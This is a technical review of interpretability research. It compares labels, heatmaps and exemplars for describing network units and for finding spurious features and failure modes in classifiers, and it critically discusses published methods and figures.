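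They tested two ways of describing a feature's effect on the model's output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's last layer into token scores, to find the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random passages and finds the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model then summarises the tokens.

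Each description faced two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, another model saw three sets of text, produced by steering with the feature or with one of two random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the pass rates for one group of features from Llama 3.1 8B:

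| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| One description from all three kinds of evidence | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the output-based methods usually score higher on the output test, often by a wide margin, but the advantage is small here and absent for one group of GPT-2 features. The stronger result is that combining the two kinds of evidence generally helped. Even the best description in the table identified the right text only slightly more than half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the test is noisy, which may explain part of the shortfall.

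They also compared descriptions from activating passages with those from VocabProj for 100 features of Gemma 2. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in "trade war". For another 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the one from activating passages, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. All the descriptions had passed both tests, so the disagreements aren't simply cases where one description was wrong.

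Output descriptions can correct a measured input frequency. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their dataset activates it, which gives it an input frequency of zero. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the two output-based methods to write inputs for 1,850 dead features, and activated 62% of the features from one part of the network and 9% of those from another. Most of the successful inputs were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so these features may still rarely activate on ordinary writing.

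Adding a second label takes little extra computation. For Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needs about 140 times less computation than collecting activating passages, and TokenChange needs about 390 times less. Both methods can describe only what the model's tokens can express, so neither suits a feature that tracks a word's position in a sentence.

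## Do keywords find failure modes better than inspecting heatmaps?

Hernandez and colleagues used labels to remove text-detecting units from a classifier, but they had planted the fault themselves and knew which words to search for. It is harder to find an unknown failure mode, a describable kind of input on which a model errs more often than usual. Researchers either look through exemplars and heatmaps for something suspicious or use a program to extract keywords from captions of images the model got wrong. Most studies test only one of these approaches, so any comparison is indirect. Keywords are quick to produce, but they depend on mistakes the model has already made, and some faults that people have found by looking at exemplars or heatmaps may cause no mistakes in an ordinary test.

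### Looking for what doesn't belong

A spurious feature is something that often appears with a class without being part of it, such as fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, paid crowd workers to look for such features in 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, workers examined the five units that contributed most to the network's answer. They saw five exemplars of each unit with activation maps, plus versions of the photographs altered to raise the activation. The altered photographs helped when a map was too coarse. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photograph showed that the unit responds to the wires.

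The workers decided whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 units, and the majority called 160 units across 93 classes spurious.

Singla and Feizi then extended these judgements to many more photographs without using words. A second group of workers looked at the 65 photographs of the class that activated a unit most, and found that the unit's activation maps still marked the same thing in 95% of cases, so judging five photographs was enough to mark a feature in 65.

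Singla and Feizi also used the maps to test whether a network depends on a feature, by adding noise to the marked region. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any part of the duck lowered it by less than 5%. Across four networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the objects themselves. They conclude that the networks rely heavily on spurious features. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that such tests don't show whether a spurious feature is harmful, meaning that it can make the network predict the class when the object is absent.

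They searched all 1,000 classes for harmful features. The people in their study judged combinations of units rather than single units. For each class, a program finds combinations of units whose contributions to the class score vary together across the training photographs. The score is a constant plus the contribution of each combination. The relevant layer has 2,048 units, which gives 2,048 combinations per class. The program considers the 128 that vary most, synthesises an image for each, and keeps the ten whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class.

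A machine learning researcher looked at each synthesised image and five exemplars, all with saliency maps. The researcher marked a combination as spurious only if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class, the exemplars consistently showed the same thing, and the maps mostly avoided the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

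That is one spurious feature for every 2.4 minutes of the first person's time. This person spent an average of 4.5 seconds on each combination, compared with the 30 seconds assumed in the cost table above for looking at a unit's exemplars. At 4.5 seconds per unit, looking at the exemplars of a million units would cost about $37,500 instead of $250,000, slightly less than the $42,000 for reading a million labels. But "does this belong to a hummingbird?" is an easier question than "what does this unit respond to?", and the program had already discarded more than 99% of the combinations.

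For the hummingbird class, the search found a combination that responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the class's training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbirds, and four ImageNet networks classified them as hummingbirds. The networks also classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

An ordinary test set might never reveal this fault. In the training data, these feeders appear only in hummingbird photographs. If the same is true of the test data, relying on the feeder always gives the right answer, so a method that starts from mistakes would have none to examine.

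The researchers could also correct the fault without naming it. They removed the positive contribution of each spurious combination from the class score:

corrected score = score − sum of max(contribution, 0)

In an invented example, a network scores an image of a bee on a feeder 12 for "hummingbird" and 9 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 5 of the 12. The correction removes those 5 points, so "hummingbird" drops to 7 and the network predicts "bee". Neuhaus and colleagues report that the correction makes networks less dependent on the spurious features with a negligible effect on test accuracy. This weakens one argument for keywords, that people need a name for a fault before they can correct it.

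### Captioning the mistakes

Kim and colleagues start from the mistakes themselves. Their method, Bias-to-Text, takes one class at a time and captions the photographs that the classifier got wrong. A second program extracts up to 20 common keywords from the captions. Some of these will describe nearly every photograph in the class, so the method scores each keyword *a* with CLIP:

score(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong images) − sim(*a*, correct images)

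Here sim is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the word and its embeddings of the images. A high score means the word fits the images the model misclassified better than those it classified correctly.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The captions of misclassified waterbirds often mentioned "bamboo", which scored 2.85, while "bird" scored about zero because it fits every photograph. Each score is a difference between two cosine similarities, which can't exceed 2, so the published scores must have been scaled up, presumably by 100. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's annotation, which records only a land background.

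In the example of ants mistaken for bees, the classifier, built from CLIP, recognised only 30.0% of ants overall and 20.9% of those in the group of images for the keyword "flower". The keyword describes errors rather than a unit, so someone who wanted to correct the network by ablation would still have to find the units responsible, perhaps by searching unit labels for the same word.

Finding keywords takes little compute. Captioning the 19,867 validation images of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and extracting and scoring the keywords took less than a minute.

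People still have to read the results, and Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to the user. Reading twenty keywords for each of 1,000 classes would take about 28 hours at the cost table's five seconds per label, more than twice as long as Neuhaus and colleagues spent on pictures. In practice, a user would read only the high-scoring keywords, so the score's accuracy matters. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, similarly point out that automatically generated groups of images never match human concepts perfectly, so people have to merge, split and extend them.

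### Does a high score mean more mistakes?

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on the corresponding subgroup of waterbirds. This is weaker evidence that the score identifies failure modes than it seems, because the score and their measure of subgroup accuracy both come from CLIP. The accuracy measure is an AUROC, in this case the chance that a correctly classified image is more similar to the keyword than a misclassified one, and it is 0.29 for "bamboo".

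The score and the AUROC therefore compare the same two groups of images using the same similarities. One takes the difference between the averages, and the other asks how often an image from one group beats an image from the other. If the similarities in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread σ, then

AUROC = Φ(−score / (σ√2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The AUROC has to fall as the score rises, so a strong negative correlation would appear even if CLIP couldn't recognise bamboo at all.

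An appendix offers a better check, because it lists ordinary accuracy for each keyword's subgroup. These are some of the keywords for waterbirds:

| Keyword | Score | Accuracy on its subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| eagle | −0.69 | 95.5% |
| great bird | −0.80 | 0.0% |

Across all twenty keywords on this list, the correlation between score and accuracy is only −0.06. It is −0.40 without the two keywords with 0% accuracy, which probably apply to very few images. For landbirds it is −0.57, and for blond people in CelebA it is −0.48. The list for waterbirds doesn't include "bamboo", so it seems to come from a different run, and these figures don't directly contradict the −0.95. But they suggest that the score is a useful but rough guide to where a classifier fails.

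The comparison with known groups is stronger evidence. CelebA and Waterbirds come with human annotations of sex and background, so Kim and colleagues could check whether keywords sort the images correctly. CLIP assigned each image to a group using words such as "man" or "forest", and its results were nearly perfect and much better than those of three earlier methods. But someone had to decide that "forest" and "woods" both meant a land background. The test shows that CLIP can find the right images once it has suitable words, and the failure modes in both datasets were already well known.

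The groups were also good enough to retrain the classifier with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the worst accuracy. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA and from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds. Human group labels gave almost the same results, 90.0% and 89.9%.

But retraining can work even when some keywords are bad. When Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man", accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 90%. Successful retraining therefore shows that at least one keyword was useful, but not that all of them were.

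### Using heatmaps to improve the captions

A caption may describe a part of the photograph that had no effect on the classifier. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by computing a Grad-CAM saliency map, keeping only the regions of the photograph that the map scores highest, and captioning what remains. If a classifier relies partly on the face to predict hair colour, the caption should then describe the face.

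The researchers first checked whether saliency maps fall on spurious features. They used a segmentation model to outline the hair and face in CelebA photographs, then measured how much each region overlapped with the map. For groups where the spurious correlation mattered, a biased classifier's map overlapped more with the face than with the hair.

Marani and colleagues then measured Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the known failure group. Adding saliency maps raised Bias-to-Text's score from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. The scores of two other methods, Domino and FACTS, improved or stayed the same on every dataset. The gains are small, since five points correspond to half an image in ten. The paper doesn't give margins of error for them.

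Adding the new keywords to CLIP's prompts also changed how well it classified images. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 55.0% to 63.1%. On CelebA it rose by only 0.7 points, and on the most strongly biased version of a third dataset, NICO++, it did not rise, although the text claims a gain on every dataset.

These results suggest that the choice between heatmaps and keywords is partly artificial, because here a program uses the heatmap to produce a better keyword. The combination only works for faults that have a location in the image. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that it won't detect, for example, a change in overall brightness or noise from a different camera.

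### Asking what the mistakes lack

Sometimes the only visible thing the mistakes have in common is that something is missing. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the classifier worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed. A caption of a missed case is unlikely to mention that there is no tube.

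LADDER therefore asks what the correct cases have that the mistakes lack:

1. A program translates the classifier's activations into the numbers of a model that links pictures and words, such as CLIP.
2. It subtracts the average for the misclassified images from the average for the correctly classified ones.
3. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences, from captions or radiology reports, that best match this difference.
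4. A language model reads the sentences, suggests what the classifier may rely on, and writes test sentences for each suggestion.
5. The program compares the images with the test sentences and checks whether accuracy is much lower on those that don't match.

For collapsed lungs, accuracy was about 98% on X-rays that matched the sentences about chest tubes and 31% on the others. The 31% figure may exaggerate the problem, since Ghosh and colleagues elsewhere report 60.3% for patients without tubes after ordinary training. That figure is possibly higher because it uses annotations instead of similarity to a sentence.

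The language model can also suggest relations that a single keyword can't express. In an artificial dataset, every image in one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, while the boxes in the other class were in random positions. The captions recorded the positions, and LADDER correctly identified that the classifier relied on them. The keyword "yellow" or "box" wouldn't have revealed this, because both classes contain the same boxes.

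Ghosh and colleagues used the suggested faults to retrain classifiers. These are the resulting accuracies on the worst group:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO, with human group labels | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 67.1% | 82.5% |

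The largest gain is on VinDr, while the gain on CelebA is less than one point. These figures measure the whole procedure, including LADDER's retraining, which makes a separate corrected version of the classifier for each suspected fault. To test the search separately, Ghosh and colleagues applied the same retraining to groups found by Domino and FACTS, and LADDER still did better. They didn't include Bias-to-Text in this comparison. Its published result on CelebA, 90.4%, is slightly higher than LADDER's, but the two studies started from classifiers with very different accuracies, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

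LADDER works better with better text. Replacing captions from the older BLIP with captions from GPT-4o raised its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 91.4% to 93.1%. For chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than descriptions generated by two specialised models. LADDER also used GPT-4o to make its suggestions, so newer models might do better.

### When the captioner has no word for it

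Bias-to-Text can only report what its captioner can describe. When Kim and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays, the captions included mistakes such as "broken nose". Captions for satellite images, such as "city from the air", were correct but didn't distinguish one image from another. They conclude that such fields need a specialised captioner.

Wrong keywords can still be useful if someone looks at the pictures. On photographs of household objects from around the world, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "cave" for wardrobes that an ImageNet classifier failed to recognise. The wardrobes were in dark rooms, often in low-income countries, and the captioner mistook the rooms for caves. It also described a squat toilet as a "hole in the ground" and frost on a photograph as a "window". The scores correctly picked out unusual images, but a person who read only "cave" would have misunderstood the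 fault.

A keyword can also point to mislabelled data. For ImageNet photographs labelled "fly", the keyword "bee" came from photographs of bees, so the classifier was right and the human labels were wrong. The keyword alone doesn't show whether the labels are wrong or the classifier confuses flies with bees, but a quick look at the photographs does.

Heatmaps can also miss signals that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may do so. Text from outside the image can reveal some of these signals. When Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER's language model the records that accompany mammograms, its output suggested that the classifier was sensitive to age. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. Using LADDER, they also found a 10% difference between two ways of encoding black and white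 in the image file, which a caption or heatmap probably wouldn't reveal.

### Is the keyword the cause?

The keyword "flower" doesn't prove that flowers cause the classifier to mistake ants for bees. Ants on flowers might also be smaller in the frame, or photographed from an angle that hides their legs. To test whether flowers are the cause, a researcher has to change the flower while keeping the ant's size and the camera angle fixed.

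*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this with concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then choose the class using only those predictions. Each concept unit has a label from the start because the network learns from images in which people or a program have marked the concepts.

The method sets each concept to absent and then to present in the misclassified images, and measures how much the class probabilities change. It keeps the concepts with the largest effects and groups the images by the predicted values of those concepts. The keywords for a group are the concepts whose values most affect whether an image belongs to it.

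One group contained landbirds that the network had misclassified as waterbirds. Many were on water, but the network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In this group, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds. The combination of the two concepts led to the wrong answer, so a background keyword such as "lake" would explain only part of the mistake.

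Concept predictions also help distinguish two kinds of fault that need different remedies. In a task where the network adds two handwritten digits, one group of mistakes came from reading a 3 as a 2, which calls for more varied examples of 3s. In another group, the network correctly read both digits as 1s but gave the wrong sum because it had rarely seen that pair in black and white, so it needed more examples of that combination. Captions of the mistakes could mention the digits in both cases without showing where the network went wrong.

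With one way of training the network, CB-SLICE had a Precision@10 of 0.83 on Waterbirds and 0.84 on CelebA, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 for Domino, the best rival method. The difference was smaller on MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, at 0.91 against 0.86. Domino scored 90% on Waterbirds in Marani and colleagues' study, so these numbers depend heavily on the set-up. One likely reason for the lower score here is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the biased training set, which contains fewer examples of the failure groups. This makes the test harder but more realistic, since someone looking for an unknown fault won't have a validation set designed to expose it.

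The comparison between CB-SLICE's keywords and those of Bias-to-Text relies only on examples. In one, the network had mistaken a group of women for men, and the keywords included "native" from Bias-to-Text and "man" from Domino. These are striking failures, but a few examples can't show how often each method goes wrong.

CB-SLICE also requires a concept bottleneck model and training images labeled with the relevant concepts. For Waterbirds, these were 112 bird attributes and the backgrounds. The method can't attribute failures to flowers, for example, if flowers aren't among the labeled concepts. Researchers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, but they would then be testing how the new model makes decisions, which may differ from how the original does.

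For an ordinary classifier, a keyword can still suggest an experiment. Someone could edit the flowers out of the ant photographs and see whether the classifier stops labeling the ants as bees, or test it on photographs of flowers without insects, much as Neuhaus and colleagues did with the bird feeders.

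## Can heatmaps and exemplars be analysed automatically too?

A program can process both heatmaps and exemplars, because a heatmap is a grid of numbers and an exemplar is an image file. Several research groups have built programs that sort, search, compare and score them, in some cases without labelling any units. This weakens the usual objection to pictures, which is that somebody has to look at them.

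### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, agree with the advocates of labels about the problem. Having experts read heatmaps one at a time is, they write, "a laborious and costly process which does not scale well". (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) In their method, spectral relevance analysis, a program groups the heatmaps and a person inspects only the groups:

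1. The program computes a saliency map for every photograph of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit holds 6 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. The pixels' scores therefore add up to the class score.
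2. It shrinks all the maps to the same small size.
3. It sorts the maps into groups of similar ones by spectral clustering, which treats the maps as points in a web of connections and looks for places where the web nearly falls apart.
4. It checks how distinct the groups are. Spectral clustering produces a sorted series of numbers, the eigenvalues, and a large jump between two neighbouring ones indicates well-separated groups.
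5. A person looks at the few groups that stand out.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. Their classifier was an older kind that isn't a neural network, but LRP works on it too. The heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a watermark in the corner that names the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs have this watermark. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

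A second fault is better evidence for clustering than the watermark, which the researchers could already see in individual heatmaps. They had inspected a neural network's heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and found nothing odd about aeroplanes. Clustering then revealed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that a program had added at the edges of the photographs to make them square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's output.

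As with the bird feeders, an ordinary test didn't reveal the reliance on watermarks, because its photographs carried them too.

The groups depend on where an object appears in the photograph. The watermark produced two groups because it sits in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs, while the keyword "watermark" would have covered both. A bird feeder that appears in a different place in each photograph might not form a group, because the program compares only the shrunken heatmaps, not the part of the photograph under the bright spot.

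A program can also compare a heatmap with a known answer. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect tumours in microscope images. A pathologist marked thousands of individual cells, and a program measured how well the heatmap's values separated the cancer cells from everything else. The heatmaps did clearly better than chance for all three kinds of tumour, but less well for skin tumours. The researchers had to look at the images to find out why, and they traced the problem to two images with immune cells among the tumour cells.

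### One heatmap for each unit

An ordinary LRP heatmap adds together the contributions of every unit in the network. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, separates them. At a chosen layer, the program keeps one unit's points, sets the other units' points to zero, and continues backwards to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows that unit's part in the decision, and its values add up to the unit's contribution to the score.

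Suppose a network gives the meadow picture a score of 10 for "pasture". The program might find that 4 points pass through the grass unit, 3 through a unit for horns and 3 through one for fences. Repeating this calculation for each photograph in a dataset produces a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit. A program can then average the columns by class, sort them or look for photographs in which an unexpected unit contributes a lot.

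Achtibat and colleagues used such a search to find watermarks in ImageNet. They noticed one in the heatmap of a photograph of a safe, identified the filters that responded to it, and then searched for the other classes to which one of those filters, number 361, contributed most. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks. But the same filter also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it for every class would therefore do some damage, so they suggest correcting each class separately.

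This kind of analysis can distinguish units that a short label would merge. Achtibat and colleagues grouped filters by how similarly they activate, and one group responded to buttons and keys. "Buttons" would be a fair label for all four of these filters, but their contributions differ:

| Filter | What its example images show | Effect on "remote control" | Effect on "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | For | Against |
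| 357 | Keyboard keys | Against | For |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | Little or none | Little or none |

The program can find the differences in the last two columns without using words. The second column is a person's interpretation of the pictures, and Achtibat and colleagues say their concept names come from their own "subjective understanding" of the examples.

They also tested whether people could use the heatmaps to tell if a thick black border had influenced a classifier's prediction. With example images and one heatmap per unit, participants recognised 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four ordinary methods, they recognised 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants still rated the new explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in.

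Heatmaps can also be combined with words, as in *ViG-Bias* and *ConEx*. *ConEx*, by Elisha and colleagues, starts with a phrase such as "yellow beak" and scores how important it is to a class. The score is the sum of the pixel values in the phrase's heatmap for each photograph, averaged over the class.

### Searching for units that have no labels

SemanticLens makes the exemplars themselves searchable. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a unit most, usually thirty, and crop each to the part that mattered to the unit. A model such as CLIP turns every crop into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists. Each unit then has a position in the same space as CLIP's texts and images. A query's score for a unit is

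score = sim(query, unit) − sim(empty text, unit)

where sim is cosine similarity. Subtracting the similarity to an empty text removes whatever makes a unit resemble text in general. For the grass unit, the query "grass" might give 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07 and "sports car" 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05.

CLIP-Dissect also uses CLIP, but it stores one word for each unit, chosen from a fixed list. SemanticLens stores the unit's position in CLIP's embedding space, so someone who later becomes interested in hooves can search for them with text or a picture, without labelling the network again.

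Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for "person", and the best matches included units for hijabs and dark skin. The dark-skin unit contributed to the class "steel drum", which may point to a fairness problem. A search for "watermark" immediately found units of a kind that earlier researchers had found more or less by chance. The method can also reveal missing concepts. For example, no unit matched Angus or Hereford, two cattle breeds that one might expect the class "ox" to include.

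To audit a class, a user lists valid and spurious concepts, and the program checks which of them the important units resemble. For "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. The audit found that the network also relied on units for palm trees, carts and Indian people, since many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. The network's "ox" score separated pictures with only one of them from pictures of real oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

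This audit needed human input, although the paper describes SemanticLens as working without it. Several important units matched none of the researchers' text concepts better than they matched an empty text. The researchers inspected these units by hand and found palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, which are the spurious concepts they name in the audit. Without this inspection, the program could have flagged the units as unexpected but could not have identified their concepts.

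An audit of 26 more classes, including "shovel" and "screwdriver", found that the network relied on spurious or background concepts in every one. Some of these are plainly undesirable, such as using children as evidence for "screwdriver". Whether others are undesirable depends on what the auditor regards as valid, since snow around a shovel is a useful clue in many photographs.

In the medical test, Dreyer and colleagues also tried to repair the network, which classified skin lesions. Using a version of CLIP trained on such images, they found units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They tried removing 40 of the 512 units in one layer, and they tried retraining the network on images with artificial rulers, plasters and reddening. Both repairs raised accuracy on images without these artefacts, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But after the removal, adding a red tint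 still lowered accuracy on other lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The search apparently hadn't found everything that carried the fault, and redundancy causes the same problem when units are ablated by label.

Some of SemanticLens's comparisons use no text. Clarity is the average similarity between pairs of a unit's exemplars. To measure how polysemantic a unit is, the program splits the unit's exemplars into two clusters and checks how different the clusters are. A unit with exemplars of cats and cars would score higher than one with cows and sheep. To compare two networks, the program matches each unit in the first with the most similar unit in the second and averages the similarities. In tests with over 200 crowd workers, the clarity, similarity and polysemanticity scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

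Similarity can mislead here, as it can with labels. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a fish look alike but may have entirely different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### Replacing the participants

In the two-photograph test, people look at a unit's exemplars and choose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave this task to a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people, to compare each photograph with the reference images. The estimated chance of choosing correctly is

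p = σ(α × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ is how much more the strongly activating photograph resembles the activating references than the inactive ones, and Δ₋ is the same difference for the other photograph. The function σ converts the result to a probability, and a larger α pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1. Suppose a goat in a paddock has a similarity of 0.6 to the grass unit's exemplars and 0.3 to the inactive images, while a street at night has 0.2 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.2, so the program correctly picks the goat. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over twenty such pairs.

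To check the score, the researchers used more than 130,000 human responses that Zimmermann and colleagues had released with the earlier study of nine networks. The score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole networks. The figure for individual units is about as high as it could be, because each unit's human result comes from only about 30 people, and random variation in their answers limits the correlation to roughly 0.82.

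The score also predicted new results. From each of two networks, the researchers picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out units that people had already seen, and tested them on 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between score and performance was 0.85.

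They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars, which is roughly $15 per unit. Even at the $3.60 per unit estimated earlier for GoogLeNet, it would have cost about $250 million.

GoogLeNet scored highest for interpretability among the 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units (correlation −0.54), a pattern that the study of nine networks was too small to reveal. A ResNet-50's average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data and then declined. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

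The program takes the same test as the participants, so it has the same weakness. A score of 0.99 shows that a unit's exemplars look like one another and unlike the inactive images, but not what they have in common. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that a model that handles both images and text could add a description. The score can also be well above chance for an untrained network, as it was for their ResNet-50. Randomised language models similarly got good label scores.

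A score that works for ordinary channels may not work for sparse autoencoder features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared standard measures of how interpretable these features are in vision models and found that the measures didn't correlate with one another. They also didn't correlate with a caption-based score that a user study showed to reflect how people judge explanations. In this case, the word-based method had better evidence behind it.

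### Finding the odd passage out

A language model feature can score poorly because its label is bad, so Paulo and Belrose use a test without labels, called intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and the task is to pick out the one that doesn't activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

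For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", four passages might contain phrases such as "won't stop talking", while the fifth, the intruder, mentions a bus stop. Someone could find the intruder without being able to state the rule. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if people can understand it intuitively and so tell which passages activate it, even if no short phrase captures it.

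The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the other passages came from the feature's strongest tenth of activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in much the same order as theirs (rank correlation 0.85) but were usually somewhat lower.

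The human results correlated at 0.84 with the model's intruder scores, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. The comparison favours the new intruder test because the people and the model did exactly the same task, but it still suggests that some features are easier to understand than their label scores imply. If a feature's intruders are easy to spot but its label scores badly, it probably needs a better label.

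Intruder detection may have its own shortcut. In the activating passages, the marked tokens are those that activate the feature, while the intruder has about as many marks on random tokens. A reader could therefore sometimes pick the intruder because its marks make no sense, without noticing what the other passages share. The 56 features are also a small sample, and the people who rated them had designed the test.

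It needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less computation. A small model converts each passage to a list of numbers, and a program checks whether the activating passages are closer to one another than to the rest. This is fast, but its correlation with the human results was only 0.48. The method compares whole passages, and the small model probably can't interpret the marks, so the method would have difficulty distinguishing "don't stop now" from a passage about a bus stop that moved.

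### What still needs words

Pictures can therefore be analysed in bulk, contrary to the strongest version of the scaling claim. Programs can group heatmaps, measure each unit's contribution to a class, match the units of two networks and rank millions of units by how alike their exemplars look. None of this requires labels, although some of it depends indirectly on words because it measures similarity with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions.

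Deciding what a group means still depends on human knowledge. The horse classifier's heatmaps formed four groups, but the grouping alone didn't show that two of them were faults. Somebody had to recognise a watermark and know that it isn't part of a horse. SemanticLens can automate this judgement for thousands of units, but only by comparing them with lists of valid and spurious concepts that a person has written.

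Searching is a borderline case, since a picture can serve as the query. But the searcher needs a suitable picture, and it may be ambiguous. A photograph of a woman in a hijab could stand for women, headscarves or faces, while the word "hijab" is clear. Some queries are also hard to express as a picture, such as an X-ray without a chest tube.

Words are hardest to replace for reporting findings. A group number or a position in CLIP's space tells a hospital nothing about why a skin classifier fails, and a program that uses a different embedding model can't use it either. The word "ruler", however, can go into a report, a search of another network's labels or instructions for collecting new photographs.

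But a person can do the naming after the analysis, when there are far fewer things to name. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs in one network. If a program sorted a layer of 2,048 units into 200 groups, naming the groups at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, compared with 17 hours for looking at every unit. However, group names leave out the differences between units in the same group. A single name for the four button filters would be correct, but it wouldn't show that two of them count as evidence for a remote control and a third as evidence against it.
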